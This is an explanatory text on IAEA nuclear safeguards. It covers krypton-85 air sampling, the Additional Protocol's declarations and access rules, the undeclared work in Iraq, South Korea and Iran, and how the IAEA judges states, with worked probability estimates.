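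Air sampling is more difficult. Reprocessing plants release gas in short puffs, and changing winds can carry it past a monitoring station or away from it. A useful network needs many stations, frequent visits and many laboratory tests. The IAEA decided that fixed air stations were too expensive even in Iraq, where its inspectors could go anywhere.

The most promising gas to look for is krypton-85. It escapes when a plant cuts up spent fuel, it barely reacts with other substances, and it is hard to capture. Half of it decays in about 10.8 years, so it lasts long enough to travel. This long life also causes the main problem, because krypton from decades of reprocessing is still in the air. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, put the average background in the Northern Hemisphere at about 1.5 becquerels per cubic meter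 in 2006. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

Their figures show how easily this background could hide a small plant's emissions. Separating a kilogram of plutonium releases at least 16 trillion becquerels of krypton-85, so separating a significant quantity, eight kilograms, releases about 130 trillion. France's reprocessing plant at La Hague released about 226,000 trillion in 2010. On average, it emitted as much krypton-85 every five hours as a secret plant might emit while separating enough plutonium for a bomb.

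Schoeppner and colleagues simulated secret plants in three places. In central France, the extra krypton was invisible next to emissions from existing plants. On the American Great Plains, strong winds dispersed it too quickly. In South America, where the background is steadier, it raised the concentration by at least 10 percent over an area of 175,000 square kilometers. If inspectors took *n* air samples at random from the world's 149 million square kilometers of land, the chance that at least one would come from this area is:

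*p = 1 − (1 − 175,000 / 149,000,000)ⁿ*

With 100 samples the chance is 11 percent, and with 1,000 it is 69 percent. Inspectors would need almost 2,000 samples for a 90 percent chance.

They could do better by concentrating on one region. Schoeppner (2018) estimates in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* that 50 random samples a day could monitor an area the size of China or the United States with 90 percent certainty. That is about 18,000 samples a year, roughly 45 times as many environmental samples as the IAEA's laboratories analyze for the whole world. A plant that separated only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year would still have about an even chance of escaping detection, and finding it reliably would take about 150 samples a day.

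Inspectors would also have to investigate every false alarm. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, based on measurements in Japan, recommends a detection threshold with a theoretical false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent. Even at that rate, 18,000 samples a year would produce about nine false alarms.

The IAEA and six member states studied wide-area sampling in the late 1990s. They concluded that air was more promising than soil, water or plants, but that a network could be costly. The cost would depend on the type of nuclear facility, the area to be covered, and how many misses and false alarms governments would accept. Later assessments have mostly agreed. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, says that most past schemes proved very costly. The Additional Protocol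 allows wide-area sampling only after the Board of Governors has approved it.

The background would stop growing if civilian plants captured their krypton or stopped reprocessing, and the existing gas would slowly decay. Until then, krypton monitoring is more practical for plants inspectors already know about. Schoeppner calculates that two or three downwind stations could check whether reprocessing had stopped at Yongbyon in North Korea or Dimona in Israel.

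## What the Additional Protocol makes states declare and open

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information about where to take samples and a wider right to go there. After the discoveries in Iraq, IAEA staff worked out which improvements they could make under existing agreements and which needed new legal authority (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, vol. 2, 2010). A committee of member states then negotiated a model text for the new authority. The Board of Governors approved the text in May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540.

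The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 18 articles of the Model Additional Protocol. A state can refuse a protocol, but if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and accepts a protocol, it must accept every measure in the model. The five recognized nuclear powers can choose which measures to accept. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024), the Russian and Chinese protocols give inspectors no physical access to any facility, and the American one excludes activities of direct national security significance.

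### The wider declaration

Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state reports mainly on its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Article 2 of the protocol requires the state to report much of the related work too. The state must submit most of this information within 180 days after the protocol enters into force and update it by May 15 each year.

The state must describe every building on each nuclear site, including its use, and its contents if these are not obvious from the use. It must also supply a map of each site.

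A state must give the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines and concentrate plants, along with the country's total production. If the IAEA asks, it must also give the production of a single mine. The state must now also declare concentrate that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards, at any location that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium. It must declare smaller stores of more than one tonne if together they exceed ten tonnes. It must also say where it keeps material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. None of this requires detailed accounts, so inspectors cannot check the concentrate to the kilogram, but they would have grounds to ask about a missing hundred tonnes.

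The protocol covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if the research involves no nuclear material. The state must declare work on conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, reprocessing and some kinds of waste processing, anywhere in the world, if the government funds, authorizes or controls it. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about enrichment, reprocessing and waste processing within the country. The protocol's definition of fuel-cycle research excludes theoretical and basic scientific research.

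Annex I of the Protocol lists 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling electromagnetic separators and building hot cells. The state must describe the scale of this work at each location. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials. The state must report exports of these every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use them.

An importing state has to confirm a purchase only if the IAEA asks about it, so the IAEA depends on exporters to learn of the purchase. IAEA staff had suggested verifying certain imports, but Rosenthal and colleagues report that this proposal was dropped before the final negotiation.

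Finally, the state must submit its approved general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

These items are most useful in combination. A government that wants to hide a centrifuge workshop has to leave it out of its manufacturing list, its research list and its ten-year plans, and make sure nothing else it declares depends on the workshop. It can do all of that itself, but it cannot change other countries' export reports, and one of those might name an address it did not declare.

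### Grounds for a visit

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the strategic points of routine inspections. Article 4 allows it for three purposes:

- to check for undeclared material or activities at nuclear sites, mines, concentrate plants and certain declared stores
- to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it
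- to confirm that a decommissioned plant is really out of use

What inspectors may do, and whether the state can offer them something else, depends on the place:

| Place | What inspectors may do | Alternative the state may offer |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site, or a decommissioned plant | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, attach seals | None |
| Mines, concentrate plants, and declared stores of impure uranium, exempted material or certain waste | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records of the material | None |
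| Declared research centers and workshops outside nuclear sites, and places using imported Annex II equipment | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | Other means of answering the IAEA's question |
| Any other location the IAEA names | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the question | Adjacent locations or other means |

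Inspectors can request access to a building on a nuclear site without any suspicion. To request access to research centers, workshops or undeclared locations, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. The IAEA must first give the state a chance to answer, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors measure declared nuclear material on a schedule, but they may not routinely visit every mine and workshop on a state's list. This spares countries with large nuclear industries much disruption, but a false entry about a workshop could go undetected for years if nothing else draws attention to it.

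The IAEA would hardly have the resources to check everything anyway. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little over two per location. The total for 2025 was nearly 3,000 in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These totals include routine inspections and checks of plant designs as well as complementary accesses.

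### Why it is not "anytime, anywhere"

The protocol does not allow inspections "anytime, anywhere", though politicians and journalists often describe it that way. The phrase does fit the powers that the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq in 1991, and the invitation that South Africa issued voluntarily.

Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' written notice, giving their reasons and planned activities. If they are going to a site for a routine inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors.

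The right to name "any location" is the closest the protocol comes to letting inspectors go anywhere, but at first it only lets them collect environmental samples, such as dust. A state that is "unable" to let inspectors in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighboring location or by some other means, so a flat refusal would violate the protocol. But the protocol does not specify who decides whether a state is unable, and a government could spend a long time arguing about it.

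Under Article 7, a state can also ask for "managed access" to protect trade secrets, security arrangements or information that would help others build weapons. The state might, for example, cover equipment or choose the inspectors' route. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear activity is taking place there.

A state given 24 hours' notice has time to remove documents and a good deal of equipment, as Iraq tried to do with its separators in 1991, but not to clean uranium dust out of a building. Notice therefore hampers inspectors most when they are looking for work that leaves no nuclear traces, such as making centrifuge rotors.

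A state may also get far more warning than the formal notice gives, because the IAEA usually has to ask its questions first. In 2019, the IAEA raised questions about possible undeclared material and activities in Iran, which was then applying the protocol provisionally. It carried out complementary access at three undeclared locations, one that year and two in 2020 (IAEA 2025). Inspectors can evidently use complementary access to visit places a state has never declared, which they had almost never managed with special inspections, but it can take them a long time to get there.

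The protocol's rules on visas and inspector approval protect the short notice periods. States must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, and a new inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Without these rules, a government could stretch 24 hours' notice to several weeks by delaying a visa application.

### Iraq's sites under the protocol

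Iraq had no such protocol before 1991. If it had, its duties at the main sites would have changed as follows:

| Site | What the protocol would have added | Could Iraq have left it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha (undeclared laboratories) | A description of every building on the site; access to any of them | With difficulty, because inspectors visited the site twice a year |
| Al Qaim (uranium concentrate) | The plant's location, status and capacity; access without a specific question | Yes, if it could pass the plant off as making only fertilizer |
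| Al Jesira (uranium conversion) | A report on any large stock of concentrate; ordinary safeguards already covered the plant | Yes |
| Al Tarmiya (enrichment) | Reports on enrichment research and on making separators; ordinary safeguards already covered the plant | Yes |
| Ash Sharqat (unfinished enrichment plant) | Its place in the ten-year plans | Yes |
| Rashdiya (centrifuge research) | The location and a general description of the research | Yes |
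| Al Furat (unfinished centrifuge factory) | Its place in the ten-year plans; a report on manufacturing once it began | Yes |
| Al Atheer (weapons development) | Probably nothing | No duty to declare it |

The protocol would have made the biggest difference at Tuwaitha. During a regular visit, inspectors could have asked to see building 80 on two hours' notice. Iraq could not have removed the separators' magnets, let alone the dust, in that time.

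Iraq might have tried to exploit the definition of a site. The state draws the boundary, so Iraq could have drawn it tightly around the reactors, the fuel laboratory and the store, and treated the rest of Tuwaitha as separate. The protocol limits this by requiring the boundary to include buildings that provide essential services to a nuclear plant, such as hot cells and waste stores. The IAEA can also ask about any place outside the boundary that seems functionally related to the site, and an odd boundary through the middle of a research center would itself have been a reason to ask. Iraq would more likely have moved the separators elsewhere before the protocol took effect.

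If Iraq had honestly declared Al Qaim's output, the IAEA would have asked where the concentrate went, and it went to Al Jesira. To keep Al Jesira secret, Iraq would have had to hide the uranium work at Al Qaim or lie about what happened to the product. It could have done either, but it would have risked a visit to a plant where inspectors could examine records and measure what was there.

Iraq could have omitted all the other sites from its declaration. It was already required to declare Al Jesira and Tarmiya, and a government willing to break one agreement would probably have broken another. The new duty to declare would still have mattered at Rashdiya, because a credible tip about the site would have been evidence of an incomplete declaration and a reason to request access.

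Tarmiya is the distant site where the protocol would have been most likely to help, because at least one government suspected it before the war. If that government had told the IAEA, inspectors could have asked Iraq about the site and then requested samples, without the compelling case that a special inspection required. Tarmiya's separators had been used to enrich uranium, so there was dust to find. Even if Iraq had offered only an adjacent location, inspectors might have found traces there, as they did outside the enrichment halls at Pelindaba in the later field trials.

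The same request at Ash Sharqat would have produced clean samples, since no uranium had arrived. Inspectors could then have looked inside only if the samples did not resolve their question. The IAEA could reasonably have argued that they did not, because an enrichment plant leaves no uranium dust before it receives uranium. Iraq could have argued that clean samples resolved the question.

Export reports would have helped detect Iraq's centrifuge program if the supplier countries had also had protocols in force. West Germany would have had to report listed centrifuge parts sold to Iraq, and the IAEA could have asked Iraq to confirm the delivery. But governments can report only the exports they know about, and they do not have to report general-purpose machine tools, which Iraq needed for its centrifuge factory.

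So the protocol would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha or forced Iraq to move it elsewhere. It would also have made Iraq's other plants riskier to run, but inspectors would still have needed someone to tell them where to go.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's government was more cooperative, and the wider declaration revealed work that inspectors had failed to uncover for years. The country's protocol entered into force on February 19, 2004. While preparing its first declaration, the government learned that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. It told the IAEA on August 23.

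The scientists had used lasers tuned to act on one isotope in uranium vapor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes three experiments in early 2000 that started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent, but some of the product reached 77 percent. The whole sample contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

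The investigation turned up more undeclared work, and the protocol declaration was only one of the ways in which it came to light:

| Undeclared work | Date | Amount | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium | Preparation of the first protocol declaration |
| Making uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium | IAEA inspections after the declaration |
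| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 grams of plutonium in the fuel, of which South Korea thought it had recovered under 40 milligrams in solution | Environmental samples |
| Chemical enrichment | 1979 to 1981 | 700 grams of natural uranium, barely enriched | An IAEA question based on public information |

The plutonium case shows how long a good clue can take to confirm without a government's cooperation. In November 1997 inspectors found two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. Sampling at hot cells was new, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously. It raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after inspectors found the particles. In 1983 it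 had told the IAEA that the fuel involved was an unirradiated item it had discarded.

The IAEA had also asked to visit KAERI's laser center before the declaration, in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors gained access in March 2004, once the protocol was in force, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, KAERI told its supervising ministry about the enrichment only in late June, and seems to have thought it could conceal the experiments because the amount was so small.

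It is hard to say how much the declaration itself prompted this disclosure. South Korea's ordinary safeguards agreement already required it to report the uranium and the enrichment work. The protocol gave the government a reason to question its own institutes and a deadline for doing so. It also meant that inspectors would soon return to the laser center to take swipe samples, which may have worried KAERI's managers more than the declaration did.

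The IAEA could not confirm everything South Korea then said. The laboratories that made uranium metal had been dismantled in 1994, so the agency could not check the scale of production. Material supposedly made from ore from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which could not have come from ore. South Korea had offered more information about this, which the IAEA was still assessing that November.

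In its conclusion (IAEA, 2004), the Board called the failure to report the experiments a "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the work had continued. The South Korean government said it had neither known of the experiments nor authorized them. If that is true, the protocol helped a government discover what its own scientists had done. A government that had ordered the work could have left it out of the declaration.

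### Weapons design and old equipment lists

The protocol's definition of fuel-cycle research covers work on uranium and plutonium up to the point where a state has them in usable form. It leaves out later work, so a state does not have to declare a laboratory that designs bombs or tests their explosives, provided no nuclear material is there. Inspectors could ask to take samples there, but the laboratory may have no uranium or plutonium to leave traces.

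There is a reasonable case for this omission. A state cannot make a bomb without fissile material, and the plants that produce it are larger and easier to find than a design office. Mining companies and ordinary armies also use explosives and high-speed measuring equipment, so a broad duty to declare such work would cover many military sites unrelated to nuclear weapons, and governments still would not list their bomb laboratories.

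The last of these arguments is the weakest. Iraq would not have listed Rashdiya either, but a duty to list it would have given inspectors a legal basis for following up a tip. The argument about material is stronger, though it assumes that a state has to make its own material. In Iraq the IAEA worried most about weapons-usable material bought or stolen abroad, and a country that obtained enough this way would need only the part of the program that the protocol leaves out.

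Another problem is that the equipment lists date from 1997. Annex II was based on a list that the main nuclear exporters use to control their own sales, and the exporters have since revised theirs. A company may therefore need a license to sell an item that its government does not have to report to the IAEA.

This should be fairly easy to fix. Under Article 16, the Board can amend both annexes on the advice of a working group of experts, and the changes take effect four months later. States would not have to renegotiate the 144 protocols that the NPT Briefing Book counts as in force at the end of 2025. But the working group must be open to all member states, so governments that dislike new reporting duties would have a chance to object.

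Outdated lists also matter less while a technology is still in the laboratory, because states must declare enrichment research on any method, whether or not its equipment appears in an annex. The gap opens when the research ends and a factory begins making parts that Annex I does not mention. The Board could close that gap by updating the annex, but it could not add weapons design to the protocol this way, because the definition of research is in Article 18 and each state would have to agree to change it.

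## How the IAEA judges a state as a whole

Each year the IAEA has to use everything it knows about a state to reach a finding. The evidence includes nuclear material accounts, site maps, swipe sample results, satellite images and tips. Sometimes the only sign of undeclared work is that two of these conflict.

### From evidence to a finding

The IAEA has a small team, called a state evaluation group, for every state with a safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the groups use information from the state, from the IAEA's inspectors and instruments, and from outside sources such as scientific papers, trade data and other governments.

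Most of this information is routine. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts a year, compared with about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols and 150 reports of nuclear-related purchases that suppliers had refused. The IAEA also gathers information itself. In 2025 it collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, Xinhua reports.

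The evaluation group looks for inconsistencies. If one state reports sending uranium abroad, another should report receiving it, and states that run a joint research project should make matching declarations about it. Staff also compare a state's declared depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centers, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding. A satellite image might show a building that is missing from a site map, or a published paper might describe uranium experiments that the state never listed.

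When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it first asks the state to explain and may then send inspectors. The group writes up its results, and an internal committee reviews them and recommends a finding. The Director General then reports the findings for all states to the Board of Governors.

### "All" or "declared"

The best finding a state can receive is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion. The IAEA draws it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

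If the IAEA has not finished evaluating whether a state has undeclared nuclear work, it concludes only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". A state without an Additional Protocol can get only this narrower conclusion. The IAEA still looks for undeclared work there, but it has too little information and access to report that it found none.

The latest figures come from different years:

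| State's agreements | Finding | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | All material remained in peaceful activities | 75 (for 2025) |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 63 (for 2025) |
| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 (for 2024) |
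| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small programs | None | 13 (June 2025) |

The 2025 figures are from the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), and the figure of 31 is from the IAEA. The last row covers states that have little or no nuclear material and still use an old text that suspends most inspection rules. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about these states because they do not even have to send it a first list of their material.

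A state among the 63 is not necessarily under suspicion. The first evaluation takes a lot of work, and more states are still receiving the broader conclusion. Morocco, for example, first received it for 2024, according to the IAEA. States with past undeclared nuclear activity can receive it too. South Korea had done so by 2014, despite the secret experiments it disclosed in 2004.

The broader conclusion covers one year at a time, and a state can lose it without doing anything wrong. Ukraine had it in 2014. For 2025 the IAEA was again unable to draw it, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared. The IAEA could still draw the narrower conclusion for that year. The European Union blames Russia's war, and notes that the IAEA found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern.

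States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, since it usually brings fewer routine inspections. The reasoning is that spent fuel is less urgent to check if the state has no secret plant to reprocess it. But if the IAEA draws the conclusion wrongly, it could miss a hidden plant and also reduce checks on the spent fuel that could supply it.

### Acquisition path analysis

From the late 1980s, the IAEA planned inspections facility by facility, with deadlines for detecting a diversion that ranged from a month for separated plutonium to a year for natural uranium. It assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, so identical reactors in two countries got much the same inspections even if only one country had experience with reprocessing.

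A state-level approach is a plan for the whole country. It begins with acquisition path analysis, in which IAEA staff list every technically plausible way the state could get bomb material. The analysis covers only the material, not the design of the weapon or whether the government wants one.

Suppose a state called Norland has a power reactor, a research reactor, a uranium mine and a conversion plant. It has no declared enrichment or reprocessing plant. The analysis might look like this, with invented times:

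| Route to bomb material | Steps to detect | Time | Inspection effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from the power reactor's spent fuel | Removing the fuel; secret reprocessing | 18 months | Highest: cameras, seals and frequent checks on spent fuel; a search for signs of reprocessing |
| Plutonium made in the research reactor | Taking uranium from the conversion plant; secretly preparing it; irradiating it in the reactor; secret reprocessing | 3 years | High: checks at both declared plants; visits to laboratories |
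| Highly enriched uranium from declared uranium | Taking uranium from the conversion plant; secret enrichment | 4 years | High: checks at the conversion plant; a search for signs of enrichment |
| Highly enriched uranium from undeclared ore | Secret mining, conversion and enrichment | 7 years | Lower: occasional visits to the mine; satellite images; trade data |

The second route is based on one of the IAEA's own examples. The IAEA classes a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if two to five years, and long term if more than five. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times.

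The IAEA then sets a detection goal for each route. Short routes get higher goals, as do those that use plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. Staff divide each goal into targets for the individual steps and choose inspections to meet them. If the chances of detecting the steps are independent, they combine like this:

*chance of detecting the route = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …*

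Here *p₁* is the chance of detecting the first step, *p₂* is the chance of detecting the second, and so on. Suppose the IAEA wants a 90 percent chance of detecting Norland's first route and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of noticing secret reprocessing. It then needs an 80 percent chance of noticing that spent fuel is missing, because 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it had no chance of noticing the reprocessing, it would need a 90 percent chance of noticing the missing fuel.

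This kind of compensation works for the first three routes because each involves a declared plant. The fourth route, which Iraq took with its uranium from Al Qaim, has no declared step, so better inspections at Norland's reactors would not help detect it.

The time estimates can also be wrong, because they depend on what the IAEA knows about a state's abilities. If Norland had already spent five years secretly developing centrifuges, the fourth route might take only two more years, but the IAEA would still class it as long term and give it less attention. The agency periodically reassesses each state's skills in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, which helps if the secret work shows up in publications, purchases or samples.

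### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The IAEA had been writing state-level approaches since 2001, at first only for states with the broader conclusion. By 2014 it had 53, and it planned to extend the method to every state with a safeguards agreement. Some governments objected that they had never properly discussed this. In September 2012 the General Conference, which includes all member states, asked for a report.

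The Director General's answer, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), made matters worse. Laura Rockwood, a longtime IAEA lawyer, writes that it "triggered a decidedly vitriolic response". Some states used the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s.

Russia was the most prominent critic. The critics feared that IAEA staff would make subjective judgments about governments, inspect some states more heavily for political reasons, and rely on intelligence from Western countries. The old rules were crude, but any government could check whether the IAEA was applying them equally. It is harder for other governments to check a confidential internal plan written for one country.

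After six technical meetings with member states, the IAEA issued its long supplementary document in August 2014. It promised that the new method would not create any rights or obligations, and it limited the characteristics it would consider to six:

- the state's type of agreement and its current safeguards finding
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
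- which inspection methods the IAEA can use there
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate
- the IAEA's past experience in the state

This list excludes a state's alliances and system of government, which answers part of the complaint. Most of the items are also matters of fact that anyone with the records can check, such as whether a state sent its reports on time or gave inspectors visas. But the list does not determine how many extra inspections a late report should lead to, so staff still have to use judgment.

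The IAEA replied that intelligence from other governments was a very small part of the information it used, that some of it had not been credible, and that it always took its questions to the state concerned first. The record in Iraq supports both sides, since foreign governments supplied both the tips of 1991 and the false Niger documents. But the IAEA identified the documents as fakes, which is a good argument for letting it receive intelligence and check it.

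Governments were still arguing at a committee meeting of the General Conference that September about what should remain "the primary basis for drawing conclusions" (IAEA, 2014). The IAEA had already promised that material accounting would remain the main basis for its findings about declared material. Accounting cannot support a finding that undeclared material does not exist, so making it the main basis for every conclusion would have undermined the broader conclusion.

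### Whether inspections shifted

The IAEA went ahead and had updated the 53 existing plans by 2016, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security. But staff were not writing the plans consistently enough, so in 2019 the agency began to standardize the method. This revision, completed in 2024, produced the time categories, detection goals and model secret plant. The critics therefore had some reason to worry about subjective judgment, although inconsistency is not the same as political bias.

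By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states. The expected number of field activities per year stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and a few had a limited increase. The IAEA describes the overall effect on field work as very limited.

This is weak evidence against the fear that the new method would greatly increase inspections in disfavored states. It comes from the agency that designed the method, and it does not name the states or give figures for each one. All 45 states also already had the broader conclusion. The critics were more concerned about states with unresolved questions, and the IAEA was still adapting the revised method for those states.

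The figures count field activities, so they also do not show whether detection improved. The IAEA had to keep the plans within its existing resources, and it moved some effort between targets within each state. That shift could make hidden work easier to find if the old inspections were redundant.

### What a clean result is worth

Imagine 100 states that look alike from outside, 20 of which have a hidden program. Before any inspections, each state has a 20 percent chance of having one. Inspectors examine all 100 and never accuse an innocent state. How likely is a state with a clean result to have a hidden program?

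| Chance of finding a hidden program | Hidden programs missed | States with a clean result | Chance that a clean state has a hidden program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 20% | 16 | 96 | 17% |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2% |

In general, if *h* is the chance of a hidden program before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find one:

*chance after a clean result = h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)*

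In the first row, inspectors see only declared sites, and any hidden program has no connection to those sites. Even if the inspectors do their work perfectly, a clean result is no evidence about whether a hidden program exists. False alarms make little difference. If inspectors wrongly suspected 10 percent of innocent states, the 11 percent in the third row would rise to 12 percent.

Repeating the search can help a lot. With a 20 percent chance of detection each year, five clean years would reduce the risk of a hidden program from 20 percent to about 8 percent, if each year's search were independent of the last. In practice the searches often are not independent, because a plant that inspectors do not know about this year will probably be unknown to them next year too. If half of all hidden programs were undetectable by the IAEA's methods, the risk would never fall below 11 percent, however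 many clean years a state had.

### Why nobody knows the detection probability

At declared sites, the IAEA can calculate its chance of detecting a diversion. If a state has replaced 10 of the 200 fuel assemblies in a store with dummies, inspectors who test 40 at random have about a 90 percent chance of testing at least one dummy. The IAEA aims for a detection chance of 90, 50 or 20 percent, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection.

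The calculation works because inspectors have a complete list of the assemblies to sample from, but they have no such list of a country's secret buildings. The IAEA wrote in 2014 that its plans would describe the level of effort for undeclared work "in more general terms". The revised method also sets performance targets for undeclared steps, which staff pursue through complementary access, satellite images and other analysis. These targets help the IAEA decide how much effort to make, but they do not measure how often that effort would succeed.

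Researchers cannot get the number from past cases either. Only a few hidden programs are known, and they differed greatly in size and in how much help inspectors got from foreign governments. Researchers also cannot count the programs that nobody has found. The IAEA tests parts of the system, for example by sending blank swipes to laboratories, but these tests do not measure how often inspectors would have wiped the right building.

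The IAEA therefore doesn't attach a probability to the broader conclusion, and it acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance. Two governments can accept the same finding and still disagree about the risk. If both initially put the chance of a hidden program at 20 percent, one that thinks the IAEA would find 90 percent of such programs should lower that to about 2 percent, while one that thinks it would find only 20 percent should lower it to about 17 percent.

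## Iran's undeclared nuclear work since 2002

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It has applied the Additional Protocol twice: voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, by the dates in IAEA (2025). Iran's position on when it must report a new plant has also changed several times. Inspectors therefore had different powers when each piece of undeclared work came to light:

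| Period | Additional Protocol | When Iran accepted that it must report a new plant | What came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until February 2003 | Not applied | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Natanz |
| February to December 2003 | Not applied | On deciding to build | Kalaye Electric; laser enrichment |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Applied | On deciding to build | More centrifuge workshops |
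| February 2006 to March 2007 | Not applied | On deciding to build | No major site |
| March 2007 to January 2016 | Not applied | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Fordow |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Applied | On deciding to build | Uranium at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan |
| Since February 2021 | Not applied | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | An enrichment plant at Isfahan |

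The IAEA has never accepted Iran's two returns to the 180-day rule.

### An exile group's tip about Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, in central Iran. The source of the group's information is still unclear. The group had the location right but wrongly described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December, Albright's institute studied satellite images and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant.

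The IAEA asked Iran about Natanz in September 2002, but ElBaradei's visit, planned for October, did not take place until February 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports with that title that year, Iran then declared a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, which was nearly finished and had more than 100 casings in place. Iran also declared that it was building a commercial plant next to it for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

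Neither plant had received nuclear material, so under the 180-day rule Iran did not yet have to report them. During the visit, Iran agreed to report future plants as soon as it decided to build them.

Iran had clearly broken its agreement in another way, by buying natural uranium in three chemical forms from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA. The shipment contained about 1.3 tonnes of uranium, roughly an eighth of a significant quantity. The IAEA learned of the sale only after repeatedly asking the supplier. Iran said it had thought such a small import did not need reporting. The IAEA disagreed, because the uranium was pure enough to fall under full safeguards.

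### Dust and missing gas at Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 the IAEA also asked about public reports of enrichment at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but that nobody had tested centrifuges with uranium there or anywhere else in the country. Iran did not have to declare a workshop of this kind. It refused to let inspectors take swipe samples, saying that such visits and samples were obligatory only under the Additional Protocol.

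Iran granted access slowly. In March it let inspectors into part of the workshop but said it had no keys to one building. In May it opened the whole site, and in August it allowed the swipes. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reports that by then Iran had removed walls and repainted large parts of the complex. Iran described the changes as normal renovation.

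Inspectors had taken swipe samples at the Natanz pilot plant to establish a baseline before any uranium arrived. Results in June showed particles of highly enriched uranium. In August Iran attributed the particles to contaminated imported centrifuge parts, according to the IAEA's second report of 2003.

This explanation undermined Iran's earlier claim that it had started the program in 1997 and relied on published information. Iran now said that it had decided in 1985 to enrich uranium, received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and bought about 2,000 components abroad. The IAEA's centrifuge experts had already recognized the machines at Natanz as an early European design. They also thought Iran could not have developed them to that level without testing them with uranium hexafluoride gas.

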